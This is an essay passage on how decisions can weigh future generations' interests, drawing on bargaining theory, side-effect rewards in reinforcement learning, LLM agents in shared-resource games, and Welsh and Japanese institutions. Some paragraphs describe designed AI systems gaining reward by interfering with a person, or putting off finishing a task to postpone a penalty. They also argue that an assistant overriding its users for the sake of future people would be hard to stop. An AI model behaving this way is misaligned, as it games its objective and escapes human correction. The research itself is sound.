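The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 for two parties who can both gain from an agreement. It starts from the no-deal point, the welfare each party would have if they failed to agree. The rule then chooses the option with the largest product of gains:

(present welfare − present no-deal level) × (later welfare − later no-deal level)

With a no-deal point of (60, 30), for example, the patch scores (100 − 60) × (40 − 30) = 400.

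| No-deal point (present, later) | Patch | Mixed | Rebuild | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 30) | 400 | 700 | 450 | Mixed |
| (60, 0) | 1,600 | 1,540 | 750 | Patch |
| (0, 0) | 4,000 | 4,840 | 5,250 | Rebuild |

Under this rule, if the city halves every figure for later residents, including their no-deal level, every product halves and the ranking stays the same. The city therefore does not need a common scale for the two groups' welfare, and a constant discount on later residents' welfare does not change the ranking.

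The outcome depends instead on the no-deal point. In an ordinary negotiation, that point depends on what each side can do alone. A union can strike, and a large customer can drill its own well. Later people can do nothing alone, because whatever the city does without an agreement also determines what they inherit. Somebody therefore has to assign them a no-deal point, and that person can decide the outcome. Someone who assumes that the old pumps would keep working, though poorly, might choose (60, 30). Someone who assumes that the waterworks would collapse before 2056 might choose (60, 0). The lower fallback moves the choice from the mixed plan to the patch, so the rule gives later people less when they would be worse off without an agreement.

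The most realistic no-deal point may be (100, 40), since present residents can choose the patch. Both other options would leave them worse off, so they would have no reason to bargain and the patch would stay. A defender of the rule could reply that the no-deal point should give later people what they are entitled to, even if present residents could impose less. If that entitlement is 50, a no-deal point of (60, 50) rules out the patch and favours the rebuild by 250 to 140. But then the entitlement, rather than the bargaining rule, protects later people, and the city must justify it on other grounds. An AI system that recommends a "fair bargain" should state the no-deal point beside the result.

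### Keeping options open

All these rules need a forecast of later people's welfare, which depends partly on what they will value. A city could instead try to preserve a wide range of options for them. In reinforcement learning, engineers sometimes add a reward for remaining able to return to the starting state, so that the system avoids irreversible changes.

But many useful jobs are irreversible. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot making an omelette. Once the robot has broken an egg, it cannot return to the start, so it loses no further reward by setting the kitchen on fire. Similarly, a system that has scrapped the old pumps loses no further reward by depleting the aquifer.

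Their alternative rewards the system for leaving a state from which someone could still complete other tasks. The extra reward in state *s* is

*r*(aux) = β × *D*(*s*) × Σ *F*(*i*) × *Vᵢ*(*s*)

Here *F*(*i*) is the probability of future task *i*, and β sets the weight of future tasks relative to the current one. *D*(*s*) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Each future task is to reach a goal state. Its value *Vᵢ*(*s*) is the expected value of γᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps needed to reach the goal, or 0 if the goal is no longer reachable.

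Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 1, and there are four equally likely future tasks, each two steps away. If two of them need a vase, a robot that finishes with the vase intact gets a reward of 0.9² = 0.81. If it breaks the vase, it gets half as much, about 0.41. It will therefore go round the vase unless the detour reduces its reward by more than the difference.

This reward can make a system too protective. If a person is eating, tasks that need the food will soon become impossible, so the system gains by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and prevent it with a baseline, a default course of action such as doing nothing. In deterministic settings, where nothing happens by chance, each task then counts only for the smaller of its value in the actual state and its value in the state the default would have produced. Under the default, the person finishes the meal and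 tasks that need the food become worthless, so the system gains nothing by taking the food. The researchers prove that the baseline removes the incentive to interfere in these settings.

This solution is awkward for a waterworks. If the default is to do nothing, the pumps wear out, so tasks that need working pumps count for nothing and the system gets no extra reward for preserving them. Krakovna and colleagues accept that a default can have bad outcomes, but they don't count these as side effects because the system did not cause them. They leave the choice of default to later work. Much like the no-deal point, the default matters here because whoever chooses it decides which losses count against the system.

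The starting point of the comparison also matters. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to open a door to go to the shop. The wind will then knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. Some methods compare each step with doing nothing from the step before. Once the door is open, the vase would break anyway if the robot did nothing, so the robot has no reason to close the door. Their method therefore compares the result with doing nothing from the very beginning. A city that reviewed its patch each year against "no change this year" would make the same mistake, because each year's growing repair bill would look like the default.

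The formula can also miss slow harm. If poison will reach the wells in two hundred years, the task of drawing clean water keeps nearly its full value, because someone who starts today can still finish it within a few steps. To protect people living in 2226, engineers would have to set some of the future tasks to start in that year.

The method also requires judgments about what later people want. Krakovna and colleagues treat every possible state as an equally likely goal, which is a simple choice for a small grid. In a city, the same choice would give an empty reservoir as much weight as a full one, so the official would have to give more weight to tasks such as supplying drinking water.

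In simulated grid worlds, the reward for reversibility failed when the task required an irreversible action. The future-task reward led to interference, but adding a baseline avoided both problems. These tests of the idea are clear, but the environments are tiny and the designers know everything that can happen in them.

### Rewarding the success of those who come after

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) makes the welfare of others part of the reward directly. In its basic set-up, a system acts alone until it finishes, and others then act in the world it has left. Their position is unusually close to that of later people. The method does not require knowing who the others are or how many there will be. The system has a set of possible value functions *V*, each giving the return that others could expect from a state, and a probability *P*(*V*) for each function.

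Before it finishes, the system receives α₁ times its own reward *r*₁. On reaching a final state *s′*, it receives

α₁*r*₁ + γα₂ Σ *P*(*V*) × *V*(*s′*)

The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the system gives to its own task and to other people's prospects. The system ignores everyone else if α₂ is zero, and ignores its own task if α₁ is zero. In grid-world experiments where agents collect materials and build things, changing the coefficients produced behaviour ranging from self-centred to selfless.

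Alamdari and colleagues also propose other ways to score the final state, each of which can go wrong in its own way.

| Version | Term for later agents | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Σ *P*(*V*) × *V*(*s′*) | Gains to some hide losses to others |
| Worst case | smallest *V*(*s′*) with *P*(*V*) above zero | A very unlikely possibility decides the choice |
| No negative change | Σ *P*(*V*) × min(*V*(*s′*), *V*(*s*₀)) | Harms and benefits can offset each other |
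| Worst-off agent | smallest αᵢ × expected return of agent *i* | A higher coefficient can mean less protection |

In the third version, *s*₀ is the state at the start, and the cap means that the system earns nothing for making others better off than they were then. The aim is to discourage harm without rewarding help. But a value function may combine several effects or several people, so a loss of 20 and a benefit of 20 within the same function leave the total and the reward unchanged. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy may be to do harm and then just enough good to make up for it. Anyone persuaded by the case of Unlucky's broken arm will object to such a policy.

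The fourth version has a stranger problem. When returns are positive, an engineer has to lower a group's coefficient to give that group more protection. In the city's table, setting both coefficients to 1 gives ordinary maximin, and the rebuild wins. If the engineer tries to favour later residents by raising their coefficient to 3, their weighted welfare becomes 120, 165 and 225. The smaller figure in each option is then the present residents' 100, 88 or 70, so the patch wins.

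A system that receives its penalty only at the end may also avoid finishing if it predicts that later agents will do badly, because continuing to work postpones the penalty. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot be the best policy if the system loses reward at every step, γ is 1, and it is always possible to finish. But maintaining a waterworks has no natural end, so engineers would need to apply the penalty at regular dates or when the system acts.

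### Whether instructions change what agents do

Engineers can train a small system on any of these formulas, but a city is more likely to give a language model written instructions. In the best-known experiments on whether such instructions help, agents share resources that they can use up.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, see what the others caught, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each agent catches 10 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 double back to 100, but if each catches 20, the lake is empty after a month. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

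The 2024 models mostly failed to sustain the resource. GPT-4o did best, keeping it going for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs, while many smaller models exhausted it in the first month. Agents overused the resource by 22% more when they could not talk to each other. Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount, and average survival rose by about four months. They describe this as universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same.

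The added sentence also told the agents the largest safe catch, so the improvement may come from that number as much as from the moral reasoning. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), which ran the fishing version three times for each set-up, suggests that the number matters. GPT-4o lasted twelve months and never overfished, with or without the sentence, but with it each agent's average catch over the year rose from about 71 tons to 116, out of a possible 120. The sentence mainly showed GPT-4o that it could safely take more.

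The same sentence helped some weaker models last longer. GPT-4o-mini went from one month to twelve, and Llama-3-8B from two to twelve. With or without the sentence, DeepSeek-V3 lasted twelve months and two Llama-2 models failed after one. Curvo and colleagues also tested a version with the same mathematical structure in which agents had to remove rubbish from a shared house instead of sharing fish. Most models that had failed with the fish lasted the full year in this version. A city therefore cannot assume that an instruction tested on one description of a problem will work on another.

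In *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) gave agents statements from a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how much people consider the future. Some agents read that they would sacrifice immediate well-being for later outcomes, and others read that the future would take care of itself. In the main test, two agents picked apples in two areas where apples regrow faster when more remain. Agents told only to earn as much as possible stripped the areas early. Agents given the short-term statements were even greedier, while those given the long-term statements took longer to deplete the areas.

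Nguyen and colleagues also added a pattern associated with long-term statements directly to the models' internal activity, and varied its strength. Greater strength delayed depletion but did not always increase the harvest, because agents that behaved as though they cared about the future sometimes still planned badly for it, leaving apples that they could safely have picked.

More recent models are not necessarily better at adjusting their behaviour to the size of a later loss. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave each of six players 40 units and ten rounds in which to contribute to a shared pool. If the pool ended below 120 units, an equal share of 20 each, the players lost all the units they had kept, with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 100%. At a 10% risk, players in a group that contributes nothing keep an expected 36 units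 each, compared with an average of 20 in a group that just reaches the target. Four of the five models nevertheless contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four also contributed when there was no risk.

When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy paid better, but they barely changed their contributions. Neutral wording made little difference at zero risk. Telling the agents that only their own cash mattered lowered most of the zero-risk contributions. With that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk. Huynh and colleagues conclude that cooperation among copies of a model is not evidence that the model adapts to the stakes. If a model is willing to protect the future in one test, the waterworks therefore cannot infer that it would protect people more from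 a large harm than from a small one.

These games have the same limitation as the tests of models' patience, because the agents who overuse the resource are also harmed by it. Piatti and colleagues point out that even a purely selfish agent must save some of the resource to get the largest long-term return. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise measures welfare by adding up the same players' rewards over all rounds. Such tests mainly measure prudence and cooperation. GovSim also gives its agents equal power, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes. That paper introduces a version in which one agent may seize the whole pool, an advantage similar to the one present people have over later ones.

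Researchers could change GovSim to test concern for later people. Five agents would fish for six months and then leave the lake to five others, whom they never meet. If the first group catches 50 tons a month, it catches 300 tons in total and leaves a full lake. If it does this for five months and takes everything in the sixth, it catches 350 tons, and its successors get nothing instead of the 300 tons they could have caught at the sustainable rate over the next six months. An agent that plans well but only for itself would therefore empty the lake in the last month. Researchers could test whether an instruction to consider later people prevents this, and whether agents act differently when their successors have more or less to lose.

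### What developers tell their assistants

A city's instructions add to the rules that a model's developer has already given it. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should consider people outside the conversation as well as those it works for. Its factors include how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects, and whether it falls only on people who have consented. The later cost of the patch falls on people who have not consented. But the constitution leaves the weighing to Claude's judgment, and it distinguishes between causing harm and stepping in unasked to prevent it, and limits such intervention. For autonomous work, it recommends particular caution before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile.

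OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 editions, tells the assistant to keep the company's aim of benefiting humanity in mind when it interprets the rules, but not to act directly on that aim unless instructed. This limit is sensible because an assistant that overrode its users whenever it thought future people would gain could be badly wrong and hard to stop. The document also tells the assistant to control side effects and generally to check with the user before an action that is hard to reverse. In the waterworks case, the assistant would check with an official in 2026, who may have overlooked the people living there in 2056.

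These versions of the two documents set no discount rate, welfare floor or no-deal point for people not yet born. An official who wants a floor of 50 for later residents has to write it into the system's instructions and say what the system should do if no option meets it.

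## Human representatives of future generations

The city will adopt a welfare floor for later residents only if somebody argues for one before it decides. Present ratepayers have councillors to argue for them, but the residents of 2056 need a proxy. Some governments have created public offices to represent future generations, and researchers have tested what happens when ordinary people decide with later groups in mind.

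### Why ordinary representation fails

Voters authorise a councillor by electing her and hold her to account by voting her out if she serves them badly. Between elections they can also contradict her in public. Setälä (2024) points out in *The Politics of Non‐Existence* that people who do not exist yet can do none of this. The five-year-old is a partial exception, since from about 2039 she can vote against the party that chose the patch.

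Political theorists distinguish between a delegate, who does what the people she represents want, and a trustee, who judges what is in their interest. A representative of future generations has to be a trustee, because people who don't exist yet can't tell her what they want.

Michael Saward's theory of representation does not require an election. A person can publicly claim to stand for a group, and audiences judge the claim. Young climate activists make such claims for future generations. Living critics can check part of such a claim. If a councillor says that the households of 2056 will be rich enough to afford higher bills, an economist can examine the growth forecast behind it. But nobody from 2056 can tell the councillor that she has misunderstood what they care about. Setälä notes that this leaves room for opportunism. People have used future generations to argue for a healthy environment,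 for particular cultural values and even for restoring an empire.

Setälä distinguishes two ways such representation can go wrong. *Misrepresentation* is a mistaken or biased view of future people's interests. A proxy who demands a swimming lake that nobody will want in 2076 misrepresents them. *Negligence* is a failure to properly consider their interests. A council is negligent if it never asks for a thirty-year forecast, or if it reads the forecast, accepts that the later bills are unfair, and votes for the patch anyway because an election is near. Negligence can also look like misrepresentation, because a council that never commissioned the forecast may sincerely believe that later residents will be fine.

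Mistakes about future interests and negligence toward them need different remedies. Setälä expects open discussion among people with varied views to correct many of the mistakes. She is less confident that it can overcome negligence, especially when present people would have to give something up. A council that already has the forecast needs a reason to act on it, such as a rule or a penalty, rather than more information.

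### Whether a representative needs authorisation

The philosopher Axel Gosseries sees the lack of authorisation as a serious problem for democracy. Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, attributes two claims to him. The first is that present decisions govern future people, so the demands of democratic legitimacy apply to those decisions. The second is that nobody can meet these demands, because future people cannot authorise the decisions. If both claims are true, every decision with lasting effects falls short of democratic legitimacy, and no commissioner can fix this.

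Beckman disputes both points. He argues that some claims to represent people can be legitimate by democratic standards without authorisation. He also denies that imposing a burden on people is either necessary or sufficient for governing them. For example, a factory that pollutes a river burdens the town downstream without governing it. In Beckman's view, governing depends more on *de facto authority*, which roughly means that people actually treat someone's directions as binding. He thinks one generation is unlikely ever to have this authority over another.

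This seems right about the pumps, since the patch costs the household of 2056 money but does not order it to do anything. The court ruling of 2027 that still binds a trial judge in 2056 is a harder case. Beckman could answer that the courts and legislature of 2056 keep the ruling in force and could overturn it, so they are the ones who govern. Jefferson would reply that a power to repeal is worth little if factions can block it.

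Even if Beckman is right, the city still owes later residents a justification for the bill, because a government can treat people unjustly without governing them. His argument rules out the complaint that the city acted undemocratically because later people had no vote, but it doesn't settle whether a proxy would lead to fairer decisions.

### Whom future people could accept

Future people cannot choose a representative, but we can ask whom they would have reason to accept. In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Byskov and Hyams (2022) propose a "hypothetical acceptance criterion", under which a legitimate representative must be willing and able to represent future people in a way that we can reasonably expect them to approve of. They compare this with a medical proxy asking what a patient would have agreed to. They mention Dworkin's objection that hypothetical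 agreement adds nothing to a judgment of fairness, but take no side on it. A reader who accepts the objection can treat the criterion as a demand for fair consideration of future interests.

Any candidate can claim that future people would approve of her, so Byskov and Hyams derive two tests that are easier to apply. First, the representative should have experience of the problems that future people will face, because scientific advisers who can explain a flood still cannot convey what it is like to live with one. Second, she should be motivated to represent future people fairly. Ambitious people can fake this motivation to gain status or power, so Byskov and Hyams rely on psychological research suggesting that people who have been through something similar feel more empathy, which makes them more willing to help. They conclude that communities already suffering from climate change are the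 best representatives of future generations in climate planning.

For the waterworks, this suggests choosing someone from a town that is now paying for repairs its council put off in the 1990s. She knows what households in 2056 will face, and she may notice costs that a forecast leaves out, such as weeks of dug-up streets.

But it is doubtful that such experience motivates people to defend the interests of future generations. Setälä observes that future people have no identities, so others can describe their interests only in abstract and statistical terms, which are unlikely to arouse empathy. A woman who has lost her home to a flood may feel deeply for neighbours who lost theirs but very little for the town's residents in 2090. Byskov and Hyams consider the related worry that communities in trouble will prefer quick relief, such as flood defences paid for with debt that later people must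 repay. They reply that present and future victims often need the same policies, such as ones that reduce poverty. That is true of many policies, but a proxy matters most when the two groups' interests conflict.

The experience test also works only for problems that some living people already have. For example, nobody has yet grown old after a childhood spent learning mainly from one AI assistant, so nobody could represent the pupils of 2030 on this basis.

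### What offices for future generations can do

Governments have mostly appointed experts, politicians and interest groups to represent future generations. In *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, Rose (2024) searched the countries that Freedom House rated as free for public bodies that bring future generations' interests into political decisions. To count, a body needed staff, regular access to government or parliament, and a remit covering more than one policy area. Rose found 25, of which 16 still existed. Nearly all were national and most were European. He excluded bodies that he could not assess from sources in English, French or German, so the true number may be higher.

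| Type of body | Typical members | Found | Still existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guardian | Scientists, lawyers, former politicians | 9 | 4 |
| Internal advisory or coordinating body | Members of parliament, officials | 6 | 4 |
| Stakeholder council | Business, unions, charities, academics | 10 | 8 |

Almost all of these bodies can publicise an issue, advise and make recommendations. Only four have had what Rose calls a "hard-power" instrument, one that forces the government or parliament to deal with their objections. Hungary's ombudsman for future generations could take legal action. The commissioner in Israel's parliament could delay a law. Belgium's federal council has a milder power, since the government must give reasons if it rejects the council's recommendations.

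Rose scored each body's formal powers out of 21. The Hungarian ombudsman and the Israeli commissioner scored highest, and both lost their positions amid political quarrels and changes of government. The four lowest-scoring bodies no longer exist either. Rose suggests that politicians come to see a strong guardian as a rival and a weak one as unnecessary. This is plausible, but it rests on very few cases, and one of the weak bodies, in Wales, was a stopgap that the government always intended to replace. The scores also measure only formal powers. An office's influence may be smaller than its score suggests, or larger if a minister trusts its head.

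The bodies that closed had lasted nine years on average, less than a third of the length of the city's thirty-year plan. Hungary replaced its ombudsman with a deputy commissioner in 2012, even though the ombudsman had constitutional protection. The deputy can gain access to the government only through a superior.

These offices have also disagreed about how much to claim on behalf of future people. Shlomo Shoham, the Israeli commissioner, said he tried to protect the widest range of future choices rather than determine specific interests. Sophie Howe, the first Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, went further in her 2020 report, which set targets for housing, mental health and other areas under the repeated heading "What Future Generations Need". Shoham's approach is less likely to misrepresent future people, but a minister can more easily ignore a request to keep options open than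 a numerical target.

### The Welsh commissioner's powers

The best-known office of this kind still operating is in Wales. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* gives the Future Generations Commissioner a general duty to act as a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs, and to encourage public bodies to take more account of the long-term effects of what they do. The Welsh Ministers appoint the Commissioner after consulting a committee of the Welsh Parliament, the Senedd.

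The Commissioner can give advice, do research and review how well a public body is protecting future generations. During a review, the Commissioner can require the body to hand over relevant information, unless another law forbids it, and can make recommendations. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow them unless it is satisfied there is a good reason not to or decides on a different course of action. It must publish a response and explain any refusal.

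The Commissioner cannot stop a project, fine anyone or overrule a minister. This limited role resembles the level of standing that requires a city to answer a future household's claim but lets the city reject it.

The Commissioner told a Senedd committee that the Act contains no specific enforcement mechanism, according to the Caerphilly Observer. That leaves judicial review, in which a judge checks whether a public body acted lawfully, and no attempt had yet obtained permission to proceed. Mick Antoniw, a former minister, told the same inquiry that the Act risked becoming a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise". The committee reported in March 2026. The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) summarises its findings that progress has been slow and uneven, that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures first, and that the Act lacks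 the power to hold them to account. The committee asked the next government to reform the Act before the 2030 election.

Supporters of the Act often cite the M4 relief road. In June 2019 Mark Drakeford, then first minister, cancelled a planned six-lane motorway across the Gwent Levels, a protected area of wildlife habitat near Newport. A public inquiry had found the scheme to be in the public interest. Emily Price, in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, reports that the present Commissioner, Derek Walker, credits the Act with helping to protect the habitats and spare future generations huge costs. The Act may well have helped, but the decision was Drakeford's, and he might have cancelled the road solely because its projected cost had risen above £1.6 billion.

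### The call to pause AI data centres

In November 2026 Walker called for a pause on approvals of new AI data centres in Wales until the government issues national guidance and safeguards. According to Stephen Price's *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres in Wales*, Walker argued that the centres will use a lot of energy and water, affecting the climate and the people living nearby, and that politicians have talked mainly about the economic benefits. He said Wales should welcome responsible investment in AI, but should not decide on major sites without understanding their long-term effects and involving local communities.

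Mansfield's *What does the data centre boom mean for Wales?* reports figures from the Senedd's research service on the planned expansion. Wales had about 154 megawatts of working data-centre capacity in 2024, and five proposed projects would add more than 1,400. The government's AI Growth Zone in south Wales alone could need over a gigawatt of electricity by the early 2030s, equivalent to about 13% of Welsh generating capacity in 2024.

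These totals explain why one of Walker's conditions was that officials assess the projects' combined effect on carbon emissions and resources. A planning committee that considers one site at a time may accept each site's demand on the river or the grid, even if the combined demand of all five is unacceptable. He also asked for early involvement of residents, a plan to match data centres with new renewable power, and public assessments of each development's effects on water, energy, land and wildlife.

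Walker's office published a poll by Beaufort Research alongside the call. It found that 66% of people in Wales were concerned about the effect of AI data centres on natural resources such as water and energy (29% "very" and 37% "fairly"). The poll is useful evidence of present opinion, but it does not measure how many people want a pause, since someone can worry about water and still want the jobs. It is also not evidence of what future people want.

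Walker cannot impose the pause. His duties include advising the government on such matters, and he raised his concerns with it directly. Price does not describe Walker's call as a recommendation from a formal review. Unless it was one, the Act does not require ministers to follow it or to publish reasons for refusing. Walker could review how ministers apply the Act to data centres and then recommend a pause. Ministers would have to respond publicly, but they could still refuse.

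The government's response did not mention the pause. It said it was developing a planning policy for data centres, would publish an update before the end of the year, and would keep proposals subject to the existing planning and environmental rules. Shipton's *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* reports that the countryside charity CPRW backed Walker, and that on 2 December the enterprise minister, Adam Price, announced talks with a private investor about an energy park and data centre at Nant Helen, a former opencast coal mine. The announcement did not strictly contradict the call for a pause, because talks are not an approval, but it gave no sign that ministers intended to pause development.

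Ministers have the power that Walker lacks. On 11 November, before his call, they took over the decision on a large data centre in Cardiff, less than a day before the council's planning committee was due to meet. *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government* (Shipton, 2026) lists their grounds, which included possible conflicts with national policy on transport, energy and flood risk, but ministers may still approve the centre.

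A pause also has disadvantages for later people. The British government expects the south Wales zone to attract about £10 billion of investment and support at least 5,000 jobs, though these include temporary construction work, and the finished buildings need few staff. A company refused permission in Wales may also build somewhere with a dirtier electricity grid, which would save Welsh water but raise global emissions. The case for a pause is therefore stronger for local water and land than for the climate, and stronger if the pause lasts months rather than years.

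In Setälä's terms, Walker has dealt with one kind of negligence by getting the long-term effects onto the political agenda. He has no remedy if ministers understand those effects but give them too little weight.

### Experiments in which living people decide for later ones

*Cooperating with the Future* (Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduces a resource game for people in which, unlike in GovSim, overuse harms only those who come later. A group of five shares a pool of 100 units, and each member may take up to 20. If the group takes no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next group. If it takes more, all later groups get nothing. The present group gains nothing by holding back, and later groups cannot reward it.

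When each player decided alone how much to take, groups nearly always destroyed the pool. A minority of greedy players caused most of the damage. For example, if four players take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is destroyed. In another version, the players voted on an amount and each received the median, or middle, vote. If the votes are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20, the median is 10, so the group takes 50 units and the pool refills. Groups that voted this way consistently preserved the pool.

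The voting rule can make groups show restraint more often without changing anybody's character. In an invented example where seven in ten people would choose 10 units and the rest 20, a random group of five contains only restrained people about 17% of the time, but it has a restrained majority about 84% of the time. Voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did. It worked only when the result bound everyone. If three players keep to 10 units each and the other two remain free to take 20 each, the group can take 70.

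The result is encouraging for democracy, but median voting protects later groups only if most voters already want to protect them. If three of the five players vote to take 20, the other two must take 20 as well. The players also knew exactly how much they could safely take, and the sums in an online game are small. A council voting on a water system doesn't know the exact safe limit and has much more at stake.

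A Japanese research programme called Future Design, led by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, adds a proxy for future generations to the group making a decision. Yoshio Kamijo, Asuka Komiya and colleagues ran an "intergenerational sustainability dilemma" game (*Negotiating with the Future*, 2017) with groups of three in a sequence of six generations. Each group discussed two options and chose one. For the first group, option A paid 3,600 yen and option B paid 2,700. Choosing A reduced both payments by 900 yen for the next group, while choosing B left them unchanged. A first group that chose A therefore gained 900 yen but cost the five later groups 900 each, or 4,500 in all.

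In some groups, the researchers asked one of the three members to speak for future generations. These groups chose the sustainable option 60% of the time, compared with 28% for the other groups. This is a large difference for such a simple change, but it would not protect the last generation very well. If every group chose the sustainable option at the same rate and the 900-yen reductions added up, the sixth group would lose an average of 5 × 0.72 × 900 = 3,240 yen without representatives and 5 × 0.40 × 900 = 1,800 yen with them.

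The experiment also cannot fully separate concern for later groups from obedience. The researchers told one member to take the side of later groups, and she may have done so because she was told to. This may not matter for a public office, since a commissioner's job is also to take that side. It matters more if city officials hope that a single workshop will change what residents care about.

Future Design has also been used outside the laboratory, in the town of Yahaba in northern Japan. Some groups of residents discussed the town's plans as themselves, while others imagined they were living there in 2060. The two kinds of group set different priorities and then negotiated a common plan. This is closer to real politics than a game about yen, but nobody could check whether the residents had imagined the people of 2060 correctly.

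*For the Sake of the Future* (Katariina Kulha, Mikko Leino and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar study of a citizens' assembly in Satakunta, a region on Finland's west coast. Residents discussed the region's long-term future in small groups, and the researchers examined whether deliberating and taking the perspective of future people made participants think and care more about them. The results give some support to the view that deliberation helps, but they rest largely on participants' reports of their own attitudes, and participants did not have to pay for the policies they favoured. The assembly is therefore a better test of Setälä's remedy for misrepresentation than of any remedy for negligence. Players in the Hauser and Kamijo games did give up real money, but they did not have to work out what later people would want, because everybody wanted more units or more yen.

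### Whether proxies give present advocates extra power

Suppose a council of nine is split five to four in favour of the patch. The city adds two seats for later residents, both new members vote for the rebuild, and it wins six to five. Nobody from 2056 has confirmed that they wanted the rebuild. If the new members had campaigned for it for years, the reform has given two campaigners a vote that their neighbours lack. An opponent who thinks later residents would rather inherit low taxes has just as much evidence about their wishes but does not get a seat.

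This is a strong objection to giving proxies votes. The council was not neutral before the reform either, since present residents alone were deciding about a bill that others will pay. That shows that later people had too little power, but not that these two people should exercise it for them.

Byskov and Hyams give a better reply by separating the choice of representatives from the choice of policy. A representative of future people should take their side, as a lawyer takes a client's, and the institution should balance future and present interests by limiting each side's power. Choosing representatives for their experience rather than their declared concern also makes it harder for campaigners to claim the role. The city must still decide how many seats are fair. Some scholars would give future people a larger say on climate policy because they will bear more of the damage, but a council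 elected by present residents is unlikely to give future people's representatives a majority.

A city can avoid most of the problem by giving the proxy rights to information and to a written answer, as the Welsh Act does after a review. Such a proxy cannot outvote anyone, and everyone can examine her arguments. She still gains a salary, a staff and press attention, which her opponents may resent. The larger drawback is that the council can ignore her report. A power to delay is a middle option. The proxy could make the council wait three months, publish the later bills and vote again, but the majority would still decide. Israel's commissioner had a power of this kind, and its parliament did not keep the office for long.

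Another remedy is to have several proxies who disagree. On a stakeholder council, a union can argue that the people of 2056 will need jobs while an environmental group argues that they will need the river. This makes it harder for any one advocate to present her own politics as what future people would want. Such councils have survived better than independent guardians. But their members also represent organisations with interests today, and may agree on a compromise that suits all of them but harms later people.

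The voting experiment suggests that a special advocate is sometimes unnecessary. If most residents would accept higher bills to protect later residents, a binding vote may be enough, and each person still has only one vote. Otherwise, a city that still wants to protect later residents has to give someone the power to resist the majority and decide who appoints that person. In Wales, ministers appoint the Commissioner, so the government that the Commissioner criticises also chooses the next one. An assembly chosen by lot would give no campaigner a permanent post, but whoever wrote its briefing papers would have considerable influence.

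## AI systems as representatives of future generations

A commissioner for future generations cannot attend every meeting where a public body makes a decision with long-term effects. An AI system could read the papers for all of those meetings and write a statement for each one on behalf of future residents. It could also speak in the debate, or even vote.

### The right to speak and the right to decide

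*Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* (Scheuermann and Aristidou, 2024) uses the term "AI Voice" for text, sound or video in which an AI system presents the interests of those who cannot take part in a decision. The term originally covered AI recommendations about business stakeholders whom managers tend to overlook, such as customers. The paper extends it to nature, animals and future generations.

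They separate the right to speak, which lets a system offer analysis and arguments, from the right to decide, which can include a vote. An organisation can grant a system either right, both or neither, so there are four possible roles. The last column of the table applies these roles to the waterworks.

| Role | May speak | May decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | No | No | Reserves time on the agenda for the bills of 2056 |
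| Consultant | Yes | No | Argues for later residents before the council votes |
| Optimizer | No | Yes | Divides the repair budget according to fixed measures |
| Collaborator | Yes | Yes | Proposes the rebuild and votes for it |

Even a facilitator can influence the result. If it puts the bills due in 2056 at the end of a long agenda, the council may never discuss them.

Somebody has to choose an optimizer's measures, so Scheuermann and Aristidou go too far when they write that it would make decisions objectively and free from subjective bias. If the waterworks ranks repairs by how many failures they prevent within ten years, the optimizer will spend nothing on a main that is likely to fail in 2045. The optimizer also has no right to speak, so the council may not hear about the omission.

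The two researchers are more cautious about the right to decide than about the right to speak, because giving an AI system a vote raises the question of who is morally and legally responsible for the outcome. They recommend that organisations disclose where they use AI Voice and what data the model learned from, and that users learn enough about AI to question its output. They also want stakeholders and subject experts to check the output and decide which rights the system gets. Future people cannot do any of this checking, so it falls entirely to the experts and to living stakeholders, who may have interests of their own.

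### What an AI proxy could add and what it would lack

An AI proxy could cover far more decisions than a human one. If a hundred cities face the patch-or-rebuild choice, the same system could prepare a statement for each, using local forecasts of bills, repairs and water supply. It could also write separate statements from the perspectives of a tenant, a maintenance engineer and a farmer who shares the aquifer, whereas a single commissioner may know only one of these perspectives well.

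An AI proxy could also last longer than a human representative. Governments have closed several offices for future generations, while a city could give an AI system the same written brief at every review of the pumps until 2056. But the developer may withdraw the model before then, and its replacement may respond differently to the brief. An official can also abolish an AI proxy by deleting a paragraph from a template, which is easier than abolishing a commissioner.

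An AI system has no election to win or career to protect, but the companies and officials behind it do have such interests. If a company that builds data centres supplied the model used to represent future people in Wales, the company would have an obvious conflict of interest over Walker's call for a pause.

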